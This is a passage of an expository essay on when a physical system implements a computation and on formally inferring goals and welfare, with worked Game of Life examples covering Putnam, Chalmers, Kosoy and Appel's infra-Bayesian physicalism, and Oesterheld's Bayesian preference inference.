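If we allow every decoder, the definition becomes useless. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for which state comes next. John Searle similarly argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*.

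A lone glider on an empty board shows how the argument works. Let $g_0$, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ be the states of the board at steps 0 to 3. They are all different, so the glider is a clock with four states. Suppose we also have two automata, each with the states A and B. The alternator switches state at every step, while the latch goes from A to B and then stays there.

| Step | Board | Alternator | Latch |
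|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $g_0$ | A | A |
| 1 | $g_1$ | B | B |
| 2 | $g_2$ | A | B |
| 3 | $g_3$ | B | B |

To make the glider an alternator, we define the physical states "$g_0$ or $g_2$" and "$g_1$ or $g_3$", and map them to A and B. The board alternates between them during these four steps. To make the same glider a latch, we map $g_0$ to A and "$g_1$, $g_2$ or $g_3$" to B.

On an infinite empty grid, the glider never returns to an earlier state, so we can extend the table for as long as we like. We could also replace the alternator with an automaton that has trillions of states and simulates a happy person. Putnam's own example is a system that he watches from 12:00 to 12:07. He divides this time into seven one-minute stages and maps them to ABABABA. He needs the system never to repeat its total state, and argues that ordinary objects don't because radiation from outside keeps changing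 them. (A lone block in Life does repeat its state, but it stops doing so if we include a distant glider in the system.)

Under this notion of implementation, any board with a glider on it would satisfy both a value such as "it is good if the world runs this happy person" and a value that called for a miserable person.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's mapping captures only one run of the automaton. To implement an automaton, a system must be disposed to follow every transition in the automaton's rule, including those that never occur in the actual run. If the rule takes state P to state Q, then any physical state that maps to P must lead to one that maps to Q.

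A rock fails this test, because slightly different surroundings could have pushed it into a state that the mapping doesn't cover. Putnam's method also assigns no physical states to the parts of the automaton that the run never visits.

Chalmers repairs the construction by showing that a system needs only a clock and a dial to implement every automaton without inputs. The clock goes through a fixed sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. In Life, the glider can be the clock as long as nothing gets in its way, and a block that could be in either of two places off to the side can be the dial. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in one of them, and between C and D if it starts in one of those. We map even steps to A and odd steps to B when the block is in the first place, and even steps to C and odd steps to D when it is in the second. If the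 block had been in the second place, the system would therefore have alternated between C and D.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each of their states has a single successor, so their structure consists only of chains of states that end in loops. He compares a system with only one possible course to a wind-up toy.

Requiring a system to handle inputs correctly narrows down which computations it implements less than one might expect. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a memory that records every input, it also implements the second. Each sequence of inputs leaves the memory in a different state, which we can map to the state the prime tester would have reached. By the same reasoning,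 any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states if each carried a dial and a video camera that recorded their inputs.

Chalmers therefore turns to combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of components and the rule determines how each component depends on the others. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component and respond correctly to every combination of component values. He mentions cellular automata as machines of this kind.

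The requirement for structure matters especially in Life, because a whole board has no inputs. The glider and the block also implement a finite board if we treat each state of the board as a single unit, but not if we treat its cells as separate components. A simulated board of ten by ten metapixels has 100 components that we can set independently, in any of $2^{100}$ combinations, while a lone glider doesn't have 100 such parts. Each metapixel depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so there are 512 cases to check per metapixel, and a working one responds correctly in all of them.

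### What the reply doesn't exclude

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock and the wall for any complicated program, but they don't guarantee that a system runs only one program. Suppose a logic gate in Life emits a glider only if gliders arrive on both input lines. If a glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0, this is an AND gate. If a glider stands for 0 and a gap for 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Shagrir argues that cases in which one system implements several automata at once undermine the thesis that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. Anyone specifying a value in terms of programs would have to decide whether to count one program in such cases, several, or only the one that a builder had in mind.

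The appeal to counterfactuals also has critics. Suppose a board of metapixels simulates a happy person, and we place a block in the machinery of one metapixel, on a path that a signal would take only if all eight neighbours were on, which never happens in this run. The block changes nothing else on the board at any step. But the metapixel would now respond wrongly in one of its 512 cases, so the board no longer satisfies Chalmers's conditions for running the program. It seems odd that the person's existence should depend on a block that no signal ever reaches. Chalmers attributes a version of this worry to Tim Maudlin and says it needs separate treatment. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal and defends a weaker form of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program, which is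 the sequence of states in one particular run.

Another reply to Putnam considers how much computation the decoder does. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on would implement any Turing machine by Putnam's method. We match each integer to a step of the machine, so the mapping is just a list of the steps. Likewise, we have to run the automaton ourselves to extend our table for the glider. The decoder for metapixels, by contrast, applies the same simple test to every square and never uses the rule of Life. This matches our sense that the metapixels do the computing and the glider doesn't. But this criterion makes implementation a matter of degree, so someone would have to decide how much computation a decoder may do.

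### Beliefs about programs and physics

Chalmers asks what the system would do if its physical state were different, whereas Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, ask how the world would look if the program had a different output. Someone who hasn't worked out 7 × 9 can consider the possibility that it is 64, and would then expect a working calculator computing it to display 64. The display therefore depends on the answer, and on their account this dependence is what it means for the world to run the computation.

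Let $R$ be a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe is a function $y: R \to \Sigma$ that assigns an output to every program. Let $\Gamma = \Sigma^R$ be the set of all computational universes. With two programs that each output one bit, $\Gamma$ has four members. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which. Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical states, or of whole physical histories. Each hypothesis may use a different $\Phi$, such as the set of all histories of a Life board or the set of all arrangements of atoms.

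A hypothesis is a joint belief about $\Gamma \times \Phi$. It can't be an ordinary probability distribution, because the bridge transform, described next, would then imply that nearly every program is running. Kosoy explains that we can only meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program if we are uncertain about the program's output and don't assign definite probabilities to the possible outputs. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian.

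Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the approach, represents such uncertainty by a set of distributions instead of a single one. For technical reasons, Kosoy and Appel use contributions, which are like probability distributions except that the weights may add up to less than 1. A belief $\Theta$ is a closed, convex set of contributions. It is also downward closed, meaning that if it contains a contribution, it contains every smaller one. The agent evaluates a loss function $f$, which measures how bad each outcome is, by assuming the worst:

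$$\Theta(f) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_x \theta(x) f(x).$$

It then chooses whatever makes this number smallest.

### The bridge transform

The next step is to work out from $\Theta$ which programs the world runs. Kosoy and Appel describe the answer by the set $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$ of all computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. If every member of $\alpha$ assigns the same output to a program, the physical world determines that output, so the world runs the program. If some members assign 0 and others assign 1, nothing physical depends on which output is correct.

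The bridge transform turns a belief about pairs $(y, x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ a physical state, into a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$. A contribution $\theta$ over triples belongs to the transformed belief $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to triples in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$ and replace each $y$ with $s(y)$. Delete the weight of every triple in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must belong to $\Theta$.

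In symbols, the contribution that results from the second condition is

$$\theta_s(y', x) = \sum_{\alpha \ni y'} \;\sum_{y:\, s(y) = y'} \theta(y, \alpha, x).$$

The intuition is that if physics leaves every member of $\alpha$ open, we should be able to swap one for another without contradicting our beliefs about the physical world. Kosoy and Appel admit that this intuition didn't lead them to the definition, which they justify mainly by its mathematical properties.

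### One program and one cell

The smallest useful example has a single program that outputs 0 or 1, so $\Gamma = \{0, 1\}$. Suppose a cell in a Life computer ends up live if the output is 1 and dead if it is 0. We have no idea what the output is, so $\Theta$ contains every contribution that gives weight only to the pairs (0, dead) and (1, live).

For the program not to be running, we would need a triple such as (0, {0, 1}, dead). If $s$ exchanges 0 and 1, this triple becomes the pair (1, dead), which $\Theta$ doesn't allow, so the triple fails the second condition. The triple (0, {0}, dead) passes. When $s$ replaces 0 with 1, we delete the weight because 1 isn't in {0}, and $\Theta$ always contains the contribution with no weight. The same reasoning applies to (1, {1}, live). The world therefore runs the program.

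Suppose the only physical object is a block that stays the same whatever the program outputs. The triple (0, {0, 1}, block) passes because the exchange leads to (1, block), which is allowed, so the program might not be running. But (0, {0}, block) passes too, so the transform also allows the possibility that the program is running.

Between these extremes lie cases in which the cell is unreliable. Suppose it is live with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. Any weight on "not running" has to fit both distributions at once. For a live cell it can be at most 0.2, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.2, and for a dead cell at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 and 0.8. So the program is not running with a probability of at most 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the limit is always

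$$1 - d_{TV}(\phi(0), \phi(1)),$$

where $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs and $d_{TV}$ is their total variation distance, which is 0.7 here.

The transform also lets an agent find itself in the world without being told where its inputs and outputs are. The agent knows its own source code, and its decision after a given series of observations is the output of a program. In episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast *AXRP* (2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes that on seeing the room it would lift its left hand, and then that it would lift its right hand. If the physical world looks different in the two cases, the world runs the agent's program with a red room as input. So the hypothesis can describe the whole world from outside, with the embedded agent as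 one of its parts. (Kosoy also uses the framework to infer which goals a program pursues.)

### The monotonicity principle

In the block example, the transform could not rule out that the program was running, and this holds in general. If the transform allows a triple with some $\alpha$, it also allows the triple with $\alpha$ replaced by any subset that contains $y$, because a smaller set only makes us delete more weight in the second condition.

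Kosoy and Appel defend this feature by pointing out that any description of the world may be too coarse. Suppose a key cell is live with probability one half, whatever a program outputs. An output cell is live if the program outputs 1 or the key cell is live, but not both. If we describe the world only by the output cell, it is live half the time whether the program outputs 1 or 0, so the program may not be running. If we add the key cell, the two cells together determine the output, so the program must be running. However detailed a description is, if it doesn't show that a program runs, a more detailed one still might.

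Because the agent always assumes the worst case, this restricts what it can want. Give it a loss of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. In the world with the block, the worst case is that the program runs, so the agent expects a loss of 1. It expects the same loss in the world where the cell displays the output, so it has no reason to prefer either world. More generally, Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing a loss function $f$ with

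$$f_{\max}(y, \alpha) = \max_{\alpha' \subseteq \alpha,\; y \in \alpha'} f(y, \alpha')$$

never changes the agent's evaluation. The new function can't increase when more programs run. This is the monotonicity principle, which means roughly that the agent can never prefer that a program not run.

In a reply to a reader, Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green room. Experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing only one, and experiencing neither must be the worst outcome. So death is always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and for other agents the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. Creating an additional, disconnected world, even one full of misery, can never make things worse.

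Kosoy told Filan that this is the strangest and most controversial part of the framework. Most people can imagine a life worse than no life, and many would say that a world could be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, so their preferences needn't obey the principle.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
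- An agent can never be certain what follows death, and a preference for death may really be a belief about what comes after it.
- We should accept the consequences.

If the first response is right, the theory may still describe some ideal agent, but it isn't a way to express human values. The second seems the most natural for anyone who wants to write down that suffering is bad. The third explains away a clear preference by attributing to people a belief that many of them don't hold.

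Kosoy and Appel also consider how much harm the principle would do if an AI used a monotonic version of its user's loss function. They expect the results to be close to optimal in most cases. The AI would choose wrongly between a terrible future and no future, but they suggest that something must already have gone badly wrong if these are the only options. It might also create several separate worlds for different users and ignore atrocities committed against one user in another user's world.

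### Gliders as computations

Kosoy and Appel show how an agent of this kind could want gliders in Life, even if its own world isn't a cellular automaton. For each number of steps $t$, let $T_t$ be a program that takes the states of all the cells that can influence a given cell over $t$ steps and outputs that cell's state $t$ steps later. In Life, the input is a square of $(2t+1)^2$ cells, so $T_1$ reads nine cells and $T_4$ reads 81.

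A finite piece of a Life history consists of a set $K$ of cells at particular times and a function $h$ that gives their states. The piece counts as real if it meets two conditions. First, whenever $K$ contains a cell at some time, it contains every earlier cell that could have influenced it. Second, according to every member of $\alpha$, the programs $T_t$ produce exactly the later states in $h$ from the earlier ones. In other words, the world must be running the computations that lead from each part of the piece to the next.

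Now let $L$ be a loss function over complete Life histories, for example one that decreases as the number of gliders grows. The agent's loss is

$$L_{\text{phys}}(\alpha) = \min_{(K,h)\ \text{real}} \;\; \max_{g\ \text{agrees with}\ h\ \text{on}\ K} L(g).$$

For each real piece, the agent assumes the rest of the history $g$ turns out as badly as possible. It then takes the piece with the lowest loss. If more programs run, more pieces may become real, so the loss can only stay the same or fall, as the monotonicity principle requires.

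Under this formula, a glider simulated by metapixels counts exactly as much as an ordinary one, because the world runs the same computation in both cases. But the formula doesn't add gliders at different levels together. If a board contains a thousand ordinary gliders and its metapixels simulate a board with five, only the better of the two histories counts.

Copies of a program aren't counted separately either. A second computer that runs the same Life history makes no difference, because the world was already running those programs. Kosoy defends this in her conversation with Filan by asking where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers look like two copies whether they are in different rooms or the same one, but it is less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two. Anyone who thinks that two happy people with identical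 lives are better than one must reject either this argument or the framework.

### Whether a world's computations depend on who is asking

If a hypothesis already includes some fact about the output of a program, that fact holds in every member of $\alpha$, whatever the physical world is like. For example, Kosoy says that the universe is always running 2 + 2.

A cell and its eight neighbours can be in only 512 states, and an agent that knows the rule of Life knows the output of $T_1$ for all of them. If it also knows that running $T_t$ means applying $T_1$ repeatedly, then every computational universe it considers assigns the correct output to every $T_t$. By the definition above, every lawful Life history is then real, including those that no computer has run, and the agent has no reason to build anything. The glider value therefore works only for an agent that is uncertain about the result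 of a long computation even though it follows from short ones the agent knows.

Such ignorance is normal for agents with limited computing power. But two such agents who have worked out different amounts of mathematics may disagree about which gliders exist. Kosoy and Appel ask more generally whether there is an objective fact about which computations a world runs. They suggest that there might be, because an agent is part of the physical world. Once it has learned a fact, its memory contains that fact, and other agents who know this should agree that the physical world settles that fact. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open and would like to see theorems about when such agents agree.

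### The revision of 2025

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the monotonicity principle. It replaces the bridge transform with a conservative version that starts from the same set of contributions but keeps only the maximal ones, in which the sets $\alpha$ are as large as possible. It then adds whatever else a consistent belief requires. Under the conservative transform, a program that the world could be running doesn't count as running unless something in the hypothesis makes the world run it.

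In the world with the block, the original transform allowed both (0, {0, 1}, block) and (0, {0}, block). The conservative transform keeps only the first, so the program is definitely not running. If the loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 when it doesn't, the expected loss is now 0 in this world and 1 in the world where the cell displays the output. The agent can therefore want a program not to run, and its values can count suffering as worse than nothing. According to the post, a selfish agent with several copies also no longer has to care only about the copy that is best off.

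Kosoy and Appel had proved that, under the original transform, narrowing a belief never adds possibilities to the result. The revision gives up this property. Suppose the agent in the world with the block learns that the program's output is 0. The only remaining pair is (0, block), and the conservative transform now gives (0, {0}, block), which it had excluded before. The program has gone from definitely not running to definitely running, although the block hasn't changed. This may not be so strange, because somebody must have computed the output somewhere for the agent to learn it.

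The example with the key cell is more troubling. An agent that describes the world only by the output cell will conclude that the program isn't running, which will be wrong once it adds the key cell to its description. If the program is a suffering mind, the agent's overly coarse description will have made it confident that nobody was suffering. The original transform avoided this error by never allowing such confidence.

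According to the post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Nobody has yet proved a regret bound for these agents, meaning a limit on how much they lose by not knowing from the start which hypothesis is true. Another hope expressed in the post is for a short list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy. Without such a list, the choice between the two versions depends on which drawbacks someone would rather accept.

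### How much independence this buys

The loss function takes $y$ and $\alpha$ as inputs, but not $\Phi$. When an agent considers several theories of physics, it applies the bridge transform to each and discards the physical states before averaging the results. A discovery about physics can change the agent's beliefs about which programs are running, but it can't leave the loss function undefined. This avoids the problems of de Blanc's agent, which needed a new translation for every new model, and AIXI-atomic, which lost track of diamonds when its atoms turned out to have parts.

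The framework achieves this by using one fixed ontology. In reply to a reader's question, Kosoy said it solves ontology identification by asserting that the correct ontology consists of computational universes and the facts that physics determines about them. A value written in any other terms still has to be translated into programs. For instance, to define a diamond maximizer, Kosoy and Appel would pick a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition and have the agent care about computations that simulate this theory. The theory could be classical physics, with diamond defined by its hardness and other properties, or quantum mechanics, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. These definitions may agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel say no single choice is right.

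The framework also can't express some values. An agent that cares only about computations is as satisfied with a simulated diamond as with a real one. Filan describes one world that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates classical physics, and another that runs on classical physics and simulates quantum mechanics. Kosoy confirmed that her agents can't prefer one to the other. She acknowledges that some people may object to this, while others may find it liberating because they no longer have to ask what separates a simulation from the real thing. But someone who wants a diamond ring rather than a computer simulating one has a preference that depends on the physical world, and the framework achieves its independence from that world by excluding such preferences.

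Even its independence from physics is not yet complete. The 2021 definitions assume a finite set of physical states, but quantum mechanics describes the world by a wave function. Kosoy told Filan that she had a way to express quantum mechanics in the framework and believed it reproduced the usual predictions, though she hadn't yet written out a full proof. Kosoy and Appel also didn't know how to apply the method for diamonds to a theory of physics that involves chance.

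For someone who values Life itself, the programs are easy to choose because the rule determines $T_t$. The loss function $L$ is harder to choose because it raises the same questions we faced when we tried to write utility functions over histories for gliders.

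## Inferring a structure's goals with Bayes' theorem

We could base the loss function for Life on the preferences of the structures on the board, as preference utilitarianism would, instead of choosing it ourselves. The blogger niplav (2023) objects that most versions of preference utilitarianism don't explain where preferences are in the physical world or which physical structures have them. Oesterheld tries to answer this for cellular automata by inferring the goals of every structure at every time step, without a separate test for agency.

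### A hypothetical chooser

To find out what a very odd organism wants, we could put it in different surroundings and see which utility functions tend to increase. Oesterheld adds that if a utility function would have increased anyway, its increase is weak evidence that the organism wants it. Entropy, for example, increases around nearly everything, so we don't usually say that anything wants more of it. Oesterheld also says we should be suspicious of very complicated or specific utility functions, since we can always make one up to fit what happened.

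Both qualifications suggest treating a utility function $u$ as a hypothesis about the structure's "true intentions" and calculating its probability. But a world of cells contains no true intentions, only the structure, so it is unclear what this would be the probability of. Following Dennett, Oesterheld gets around this by equating intention with purpose. He treats "$u$ is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "someone who wanted to maximize $u$ chose this structure". Nobody actually chose it, but the second statement describes a way the data could have come about, which is what Bayes' theorem needs:

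$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}.$$

Here $str@i$ is the event that the structure $str$ exists at step $i$. The likelihood $P(str@i \mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with the goal $u$ would fill these cells this way at step $i$. For each goal, the likelihoods of all possible structures on the same cells add up to 1. Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's simplicity prior for $P(u)$. The denominator is the sum of $P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)$ over all goals.

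The time step is part of the data because utility functions apply to whole histories. Without the time step, identical structures in the same place at different times would have the same utility function, so a structure that wanted something for itself would also have to want it for the others.

### A block and three goals

Suppose the chooser has to fill a two-by-two square of cells on an otherwise empty Life board. There are sixteen ways to do this, and we find a block there. To keep the example small, we consider only three goals:

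| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the block | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every history is equally good | 1/2 | 1/16 | 2/11 |
| A: the board never changes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 8/11 |
| B: a certain distant cell is live at the next step | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/11 |

A chooser with no goal picks at random, so each structure has a likelihood of 1/16. A chooser with goal B also picks at random, because nothing in the square can affect the distant cell in one step. Only the block and four dead cells achieve A. The other structures all change, since one or two live cells die at once and three become a block. A chooser who wants A and makes no mistakes therefore picks the block half the time.

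The products of prior and likelihood are 2/64, 8/64 and 1/64. They add up to 11/64, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. Finding a block raises the probability of A from 25 percent to about 73 percent.

If A is instead an easier goal, such as the upper left cell starting out live, then eight of the sixteen structures, including the block, achieve it equally well. The likelihood of the block given A falls to 1/8, and the posteriors become 2/5 for no goal, 2/5 for A and 1/5 for B. The block still achieves A perfectly, but this is much weaker evidence for A because so many other structures do too, which is how the formula accounts for entropy.

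It also helps with the eater, whose behaviour could never favour a narrow goal over a wider one that contains it. The narrow goal now has an advantage, because fewer structures achieve it and each is therefore more likely given that goal. The danger is now that the inferred goal will be too narrow. The narrowest possible goal is that this exact structure should exist here and now, and only the prior counts against it.

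### Adding everyone up

Oesterheld defines the welfare of a structure in a history $h$ as its average utility over all possible goals:

$$U_{str@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

Let A and B each be worth 1 if they come true and 0 otherwise, and let the absence of a goal be worth 0 in every history. If the block stays alone on its board forever, A comes true and B doesn't, so the block's welfare is 8/11.

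There are uncountably many utility functions, so this sum can converge only if all but countably many terms are zero. Solomonoff's prior meets this condition because it gives positive probability only to computable functions. Oesterheld calls the result an expected utility, although there is no actual utility that we are uncertain about. Only the structure exists, so in his view no measure of its welfare is more real than this average.

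The value of a history is the sum of the welfare of all structures at all times:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \;\sum_{Spc} \;\sum_u P\big(u \mid h(i)|_{Spc}\,@i\big)\,u(h).$$

The middle sum runs over all finite sets of cells $Spc$, and $h(i)|_{Spc}$ is the structure that occupies those cells at step $i$. Unlike Harsanyi's formula, this one needs no list of agents. Once the prior and the likelihood are fixed, the history determines everything else.

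Oesterheld treats a structure's possible goals as competing hypotheses, so their probabilities add up to 1. He also considers letting a structure have several goals or none, just as a patient can have several diseases. He prefers to keep the total at 1 and, for meaningless structures, assign most of the probability to constant utility functions, which value all histories equally. These correspond to having no goal, and he considers them irrelevant to decisions.

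### Which structures dominate the total

Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. He can't rule this out because the formula is incomputable, which also makes the formula hard to discuss as a moral principle, since nobody can see what would follow from it. But we can check a few simple cases by hand.

If our square contains a single live cell, which dies at the next step, nobody who wanted A would have chosen it. The posteriors are then 2/3 for no goal, 0 for A and 1/3 for B. B is therefore more probable for the single cell than for the block, although neither structure can affect B. In general, a goal that a structure can't affect has the same likelihood as no goal, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. The posterior for a meaningless structure will therefore be mostly on constant utility functions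 only if the prior strongly favours them.

Empty space is a more serious problem. In our example, four dead cells have the same posteriors as the block. A chooser with no goal would pick a patch of 100 dead cells with probability $2^{-100}$, while one who wanted the patch to be dead would pick it every time. If this goal takes 40 more bits to describe than having no goal, its prior is smaller by a factor of $2^{40}$, but the odds in favour of the goal are still $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, to 1. Most of a Life board is usually empty, so the total could consist largely of preferences for emptiness attributed to empty space. Oesterheld expects the prior to exclude goals tailored to a particular structure. This works when the structure is complicated, but an empty patch has a short description.

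The total also counts every agent many times. A board of ten by ten cells has $2^{100}$ sets of cells, and $2^{96}$ of them contain the whole four-cell block. Adding a cell that makes no difference to any of the goals halves every likelihood and leaves the posteriors unchanged, so the larger structure has the block's preferences too. Only $2^{93}$ sets contain the seven-cell eater, so the effect of such extra cells alone is that the formula counts the block eight times as often as the eater, and about 70 trillion times as often as a pattern of fifty cells. An agent complicated enough to have interesting preferences would presumably need far more than fifty.

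Oesterheld doesn't discuss overlapping structures. We could count only the structures that pass some test for being an entity or an agent, but he wanted to avoid such a test. We could also give each structure a weight. He mentions that a version of utilitarianism by the computer scientist James Gips does this for agents, but someone would have to choose the weights.

On an infinite grid, infinitely many sets contain the block, so its welfare adds an infinite amount at every step. Oesterheld proposes comparing histories term by term, which helps if one history is better for every structure. If one is better for the block and the other for the eater, the comparison contains infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative terms. The result can then depend on the order of the terms, and he has no rule for ordering them.

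### Comparing one structure's utility with another's

The utility functions $u$ and $2u$ express the same preferences, but $2u$ has twice as much influence on the total. Oesterheld acknowledges that his formula makes this problem explicit but doesn't solve it. He proposes either ignoring it or hoping that applying the same procedure to everyone's utility functions is fair enough. Restricting all utilities to the interval from 0 to 1 would at least prevent a structure from having unlimited influence.

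Even on a fixed scale, we have to decide what utility to assign to having no goal. For a given structure the choice makes no difference, because it adds the same constant to every history. But different histories contain different structures, and these put different weights on the constant. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. If having no goal gets 0, a structure whose goals all fail is no worse off than one without goals, so creating it can never lower the total. If having no goal gets 1, a structure with even one unfulfilled goal is worse off than one without any, so the best world would contain no goals except perfectly satisfied ones. The monotonicity principle in Kosoy and Appel's framework had the same consequence as choosing 0, and they needed a new bridge transform to remove it. Here we would only have to choose a value in between, but we can't derive that value from the cells or from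 Bayes' theorem.

### How the chooser chooses

The likelihood depends on what a rational chooser would do, and philosophers disagree about that. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it would be evidence for. Suppose the goal is for a glider gun to exist at some point in the history. A glider is evidence of a gun somewhere behind it, so an evidential chooser who wants guns will tend to pick gliders. A causal chooser doesn't have this reason to pick them, because placing a glider on the board doesn't create a gun in the past. The same glider therefore counts as wanting guns under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

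We could avoid this example by letting utility functions apply only to what happens after the structure appears. Oesterheld considers this but rejects it because of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on a prediction of what you will choose. He thinks that ignoring the past would neglect how it can depend on a present action. He concludes that specifying the likelihood seems to require solving the problem of normative decision theory, which he leaves open.

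We also have to decide what the chooser knows. Our chooser knew that the rest of the board was empty. If it had expected a stream of gliders, a block might have been a poor way to keep the board from changing, while an eater might have been a good way to clear the gliders. The goal we infer for the eater would then depend partly on what the imaginary chooser expected to happen near it.

### Happiness instead of satisfied preferences

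A preference can come true without anyone noticing. Hedonistic utilitarians, who care about how well beings feel, would not count this as an improvement in anyone's welfare. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, posted in 2018, adapts the formula to a view known as attitudinal hedonism. On this view, an agent is happy to the extent that it believes its preferences are satisfied. He replaces the actual utility of the history with the utility we would expect if we knew only the agent's physical state $a$:

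$$H_{a@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid a@i)\;E[u(h) \mid a].$$

His example is Anna, whose main goal is to protect the environment. She has read books and statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, all of which left traces in her brain. If those traces indicate that the environment is in a bad state, the formula counts her as unhappy, regardless of the environment's actual state.

In Life, the new formula changes what the value depends on. Suppose two boards each contain a glider in the same place at the same step, but only one glider has debris in its path. If a glider's goal is to keep flying, the original formula assigns the two gliders different welfare. The new formula assigns them the same welfare because both carry the same information. The new formula also requires a probability for every possible history.

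Oesterheld has several objections to his own definition. It assumes that agents know everything an ideal observer could infer from their bodies, although agents can't inspect their whole physical state or draw every conclusion from it. People also reason badly. For example, the information available to Bob may imply a 0.01 percent chance that he will die in a car crash next year, but he thinks he is a better driver than most and puts it at 0.0001 percent, so he is happier than the formula implies. Looking at the algorithm an agent runs instead of its physical details might fix this, but we would first have to know which computations the cells are running.

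The definition also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, whereas people who win the lottery are much happier at first than later. Basing happiness on recent changes in belief would fix this, but we would have to know which earlier structure was the same agent. Oesterheld also suggests giving more weight to beliefs the agent is currently thinking about.

### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy infers goals from programs instead of structures. The bridge transform determines which programs a world runs, and each agent $G$ is a program with inputs and outputs. It therefore has a policy, a rule that determines its action after any series of observations. The forum post *PreDCA* explains her proposal and gives the probability of a utility function $U$ as

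$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi) \ge U(\lceil G\rceil,G^*)\,\big]}.$$

$K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, so the numerator is a simplicity prior. $G^*$ is the agent's actual policy, and $U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)$ is the utility of the world if the policy $\pi$ takes its place. The denominator is the probability that a random policy, drawn from a distribution $\xi$, does at least as well as the agent. A goal is therefore likely if it is simple and few policies achieve it as well as the agent does. (The post first had the inequality the wrong way round, because Kosoy works with losses, and a reader pointed out the mistake.)

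We can apply this to the block by treating each way of filling the square as a policy. Let $\xi$ give all sixteen the same probability, and use our earlier priors in place of $2^{-K(U)}$. There is a 2/16 probability that a random structure achieves A as well as the block does, so the weight of A is 1/4 divided by 1/8, or 2. Every structure does equally well on the other two goals, so their weights stay at 1/2 and 1/4. The posteriors are again 8/11 for A, and 2/11 and 1/11 for the other two. The results also match Oesterheld's in the case with eight suitable structures.

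The two rules agree here because the block achieves A perfectly. They disagree about the single live cell, which fails completely at A. Oesterheld's rule gives A a probability of zero if the chooser never makes mistakes. Under Kosoy's rule, every structure does at least as well as the lone cell, so the denominator is 1 and A keeps its prior probability of 1/4. Because the denominator can never be greater than 1, Kosoy's rule can raise a goal above its prior probability when a structure succeeds at it, but never lowers it when the structure fails.

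### What counts as a random policy

The result depends heavily on $\xi$. A reader of *PreDCA* supposed that all sequences of actions were equally likely and worried that the rule would then ascribe to them the goal of acting exactly as their own brain would. Suppose a program is 1,000 bits long and makes 5,000 choices between two actions. The goal of acting exactly like this program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a random policy matches all the choices with a probability of only $2^{-5000}$. The rule therefore favours this useless goal over having no goal by a factor of about $2^{4000}$. For the same reason, our patch of empty space appeared to have the goal of being empty.

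Another reader argued that this would happen even if the brain's description were very long, because each further action adds one symbol to the goal but makes a random match $N$ times less likely, where $N$ is the number of possible actions. This is correct only if each symbol takes fewer than $\log_2 N$ bits. Specifying one action out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which exactly cancels the gain. So the problem arises only for behaviour that can be described more briefly than by listing its actions, though that includes most behaviour that anyone would call purposeful.

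The second reader's solution was to use a simplicity prior for policies too. A random policy is then the program itself with probability roughly $2^{-1000}$. The goal therefore gains a factor of $2^{1000}$, which only cancels the penalty for the length of its own description, so it has no advantage over having no goal. A simpler goal can do better if only complicated policies match the agent's performance. The same change would help Oesterheld. If a chooser without a goal were more likely to pick simple structures, we would expect it to pick something like an empty patch, and we would no longer have to suppose that the patch had the goal of being empty.

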